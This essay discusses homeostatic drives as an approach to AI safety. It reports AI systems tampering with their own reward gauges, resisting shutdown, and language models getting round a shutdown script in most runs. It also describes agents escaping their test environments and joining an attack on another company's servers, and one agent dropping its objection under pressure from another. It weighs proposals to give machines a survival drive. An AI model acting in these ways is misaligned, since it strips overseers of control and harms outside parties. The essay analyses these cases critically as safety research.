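If the robot's drive depends on a gauge reading, the robot can satisfy it by tampering with the gauge. A set point doesn't prevent this, but it may limit what the robot does afterwards. A maximiser that gains control of its own reward signal might keep raising the signal and guarding it. A robot that has locked its gauge at the set point of 80 has no deviation left to correct, so it rests until its battery runs out. If the gauge measures the robot's own battery, the loss falls mainly on the owner. If it measures a patient's blood sugar, the patient could die while every reading stays on target.

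Hudson's method addresses the related problem of an agent rewriting its own goal. The agent receives its reward after it chooses an action but before the action takes effect, so it gains nothing by rewriting the goal afterwards. However, this doesn't stop the agent from tampering with a gauge. If the old goal refers to the gauge's reading, an action that falsifies future readings still has a high value under that goal. The designer needs readings that the agent can't easily alter, or a goal that depends on several independent measurements.

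The simulation in *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) made success depend on the agent's real situation instead of a reading of it. Small programs took turns controlling a simulated body that searched a dish for food. Each program had a clock that ran 20 times more slowly near food. When the clock ran out, a mutated copy of one of the surviving programs took over the body. The programs received no reward, but those that kept the body near food lasted longer and left more copies.

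In one version, Shkolnikov swapped the meanings of the left and right food signals halfway through. Programs that could no longer adapt steered away from the food, while a population that kept changing acquired a new steering rule. A false food signal wouldn't have kept any program running longer, because how long a program ran depended on the body's actual position. But the population corrected its steering only through a long succession of programs that ran out of time. A single robot that falsifies its charge reading and then runs out of power cannot learn from the mistake.

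### Whose variables the agent regulates

A set point doesn't by itself make an agent resist being switched off. Much depends on what the set point is for.

| What the agent regulates | Example | Does shutdown count as a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own survival | Staying in operation | Yes, directly |
| Its own body | A charge of 80 points | Only if the drive still counts after shutdown and the battery drains |
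| A task's quantity | 100 paperclips in a box | Only if the number would then change |
| A person's needs | A patient's room at 21 °C | Only if nobody else takes over |

An agent that heats a patient's room has an indirect reason to stay on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it (quoted in Hudson), "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." That reason disappears if a nurse or another machine takes over the heating, but an agent that values its own survival would still have a reason to stay on.

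Regulating someone else's needs carries other risks. An agent that regulates only room temperature might lock the window against the patient's wishes. The advantage of bounded goals concerns shutdown, and the designer still has to choose targets that the person would accept.

Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that explains more precisely why an agent would resist being shut down. An agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its off button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences.

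A homeostatic agent could switch between these two cases. The robot would have an incentive to be off during the long heatwave described earlier, when its internal penalties exceeded its task reward, and to stay on during a cool day with parcels to deliver. An operator could therefore test the off button in good conditions and learn little about how the robot would behave in bad ones.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests giving an AI system the goal of being shut down, but making this hard enough that only an unexpectedly capable system could achieve it. Shutdown would then work like a safety valve that opens at a certain pressure. Conitzer recognises that the system must not achieve its goal by destructive means, such as, in the extreme case, blowing up the world.

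Language models can also resist shutdown even when they haven't been designed with a need to survive. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who asked 13 models to solve maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown.

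These models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The task also involved no serious harm, so Thorstad considers it weak evidence about catastrophic cases. Clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, which fits better with models trying to finish their assigned task than with models valuing survival for its own sake. If a designer made survival a need, the agent would have to weigh that need against an instruction to shut down. Hudson's transformation wouldn't solve this, because it works only for goals that don't include self-preservation as an end in itself.

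### Machines with something at stake

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose giving intelligent agents their own overarching goal of self-preservation, which the agents would pursue through homeostasis. They object that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals these are. They expect machines designed this way to have an equivalent of feelings and to work better in varied environments.

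Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot has no reason to attend to its own condition as long as people keep its wiring, current and temperature in order. A robot made of soft materials with embedded sensors could detect a cut in its skin and start a repair. Man and Damasio expect a robot concerned with its own survival to find creative solutions to problems its programmers didn't foresee. Its basic goals and values would be "organically discovered", not designed from outside.

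Man and Damasio don't think such a robot would be dangerous if it also had empathy, and they suggest two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, go further in *Science Robotics*. They argue that existing approaches to artificial empathy overlook feeling and so promote sociopathic behaviour, and that protecting people requires AI that is vulnerable and fully empathic.

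Part of this has experimental support. In Yoshida and Man's coupling experiment, agents reliably fed a partner only when the partner's drive counted as part of their own. The experiment didn't include a partner who wanted to switch the agent off. It gave the partner's drive half the weight of the agent's own, so an agent would accept a loss of its own only if the partner's drive fell by more than twice as much. An operator who presses the off button on a suspicion may not be hungry, hurt or distressed, so empathy would give the agent little reason to comply.

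Science News reporter Tom Siegfried called the hope for sociable robots perhaps "a bit optimistic". He also pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics rank a robot's self-protection below protecting and obeying people. Man and Damasio's two rules contain no such ranking.

Shkolnikov's simulated dish offers a small test of organically discovered goals. In its first version, a rough guidance signal brought the body close to the food, and Shkolnikov expected the programs to learn to use local sensors for the rest. Instead, the surviving programs pushed backwards almost constantly, which kept the body too slow to turn and, together with the guidance signal, held it just inside the feeding area. A hand-built program that steered by the sensors did better. The backward push was harmless, but Shkolnikov hadn't intended it, and it persisted because it kept the programs running. Such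 a simple simulation is weak evidence of how often a large AI system would do the same. Shkolnikov also proposes coupling an internal drive of this kind to a language model, but hasn't tested the combination.

### A few wants that govern a large system

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador also takes hunger as a model for AI safety, but because of its lasting control over behaviour. In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), he argues that in biological brains a small set of wants durably controls a much larger cognitive system. His main example is an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of their separate environments during a cybersecurity test. Some 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face, that lasted several days.

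One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went back to work when another agent urged it on. Zador argues in The Transmitter that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but didn't care. By his definition, a system knows about a harm if it represents it internally, and cares about the harm if that representation affects its behaviour.

These agents resemble the robot at the junction that had a working gauge but gave breakdowns no weight. The resemblance is imperfect because the harm seems to have had some weight for the one agent that objected at first and the few that walked away. In the agent that objected, that weight was too small to withstand pressure from another agent. Zador's point about durability is therefore more useful than a simple division between knowing and caring. The Transmitter describes the last round of a language model's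 training, which rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, as a veneer that people can easily strip away.

The incident is evidence of the problem, but it doesn't show that wants modelled on hunger would solve it. A hungry animal seeks food no matter who owns the food, so a designer would still have to find wants that protect other people. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador suggests looking for inspiration for alignment in social species, which cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly, and in how humans have harnessed those instincts through domestication. He doesn't give a method for applying this to an AI system.

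Zador's small set of wants also contrasts with Pihlakas's preference for many objectives. Nayebi gives a reason to keep the set small, citing earlier work that found inherent complexity barriers to alignment when there are too many objectives. Nayebi's own small set is designed to make an agent accept shutdown, which hunger doesn't do. A want durable enough to withstand a malicious user may also withstand an operator who discovers it is the wrong want, so the designer would have to make acceptance of correction one of the durable wants from the start.
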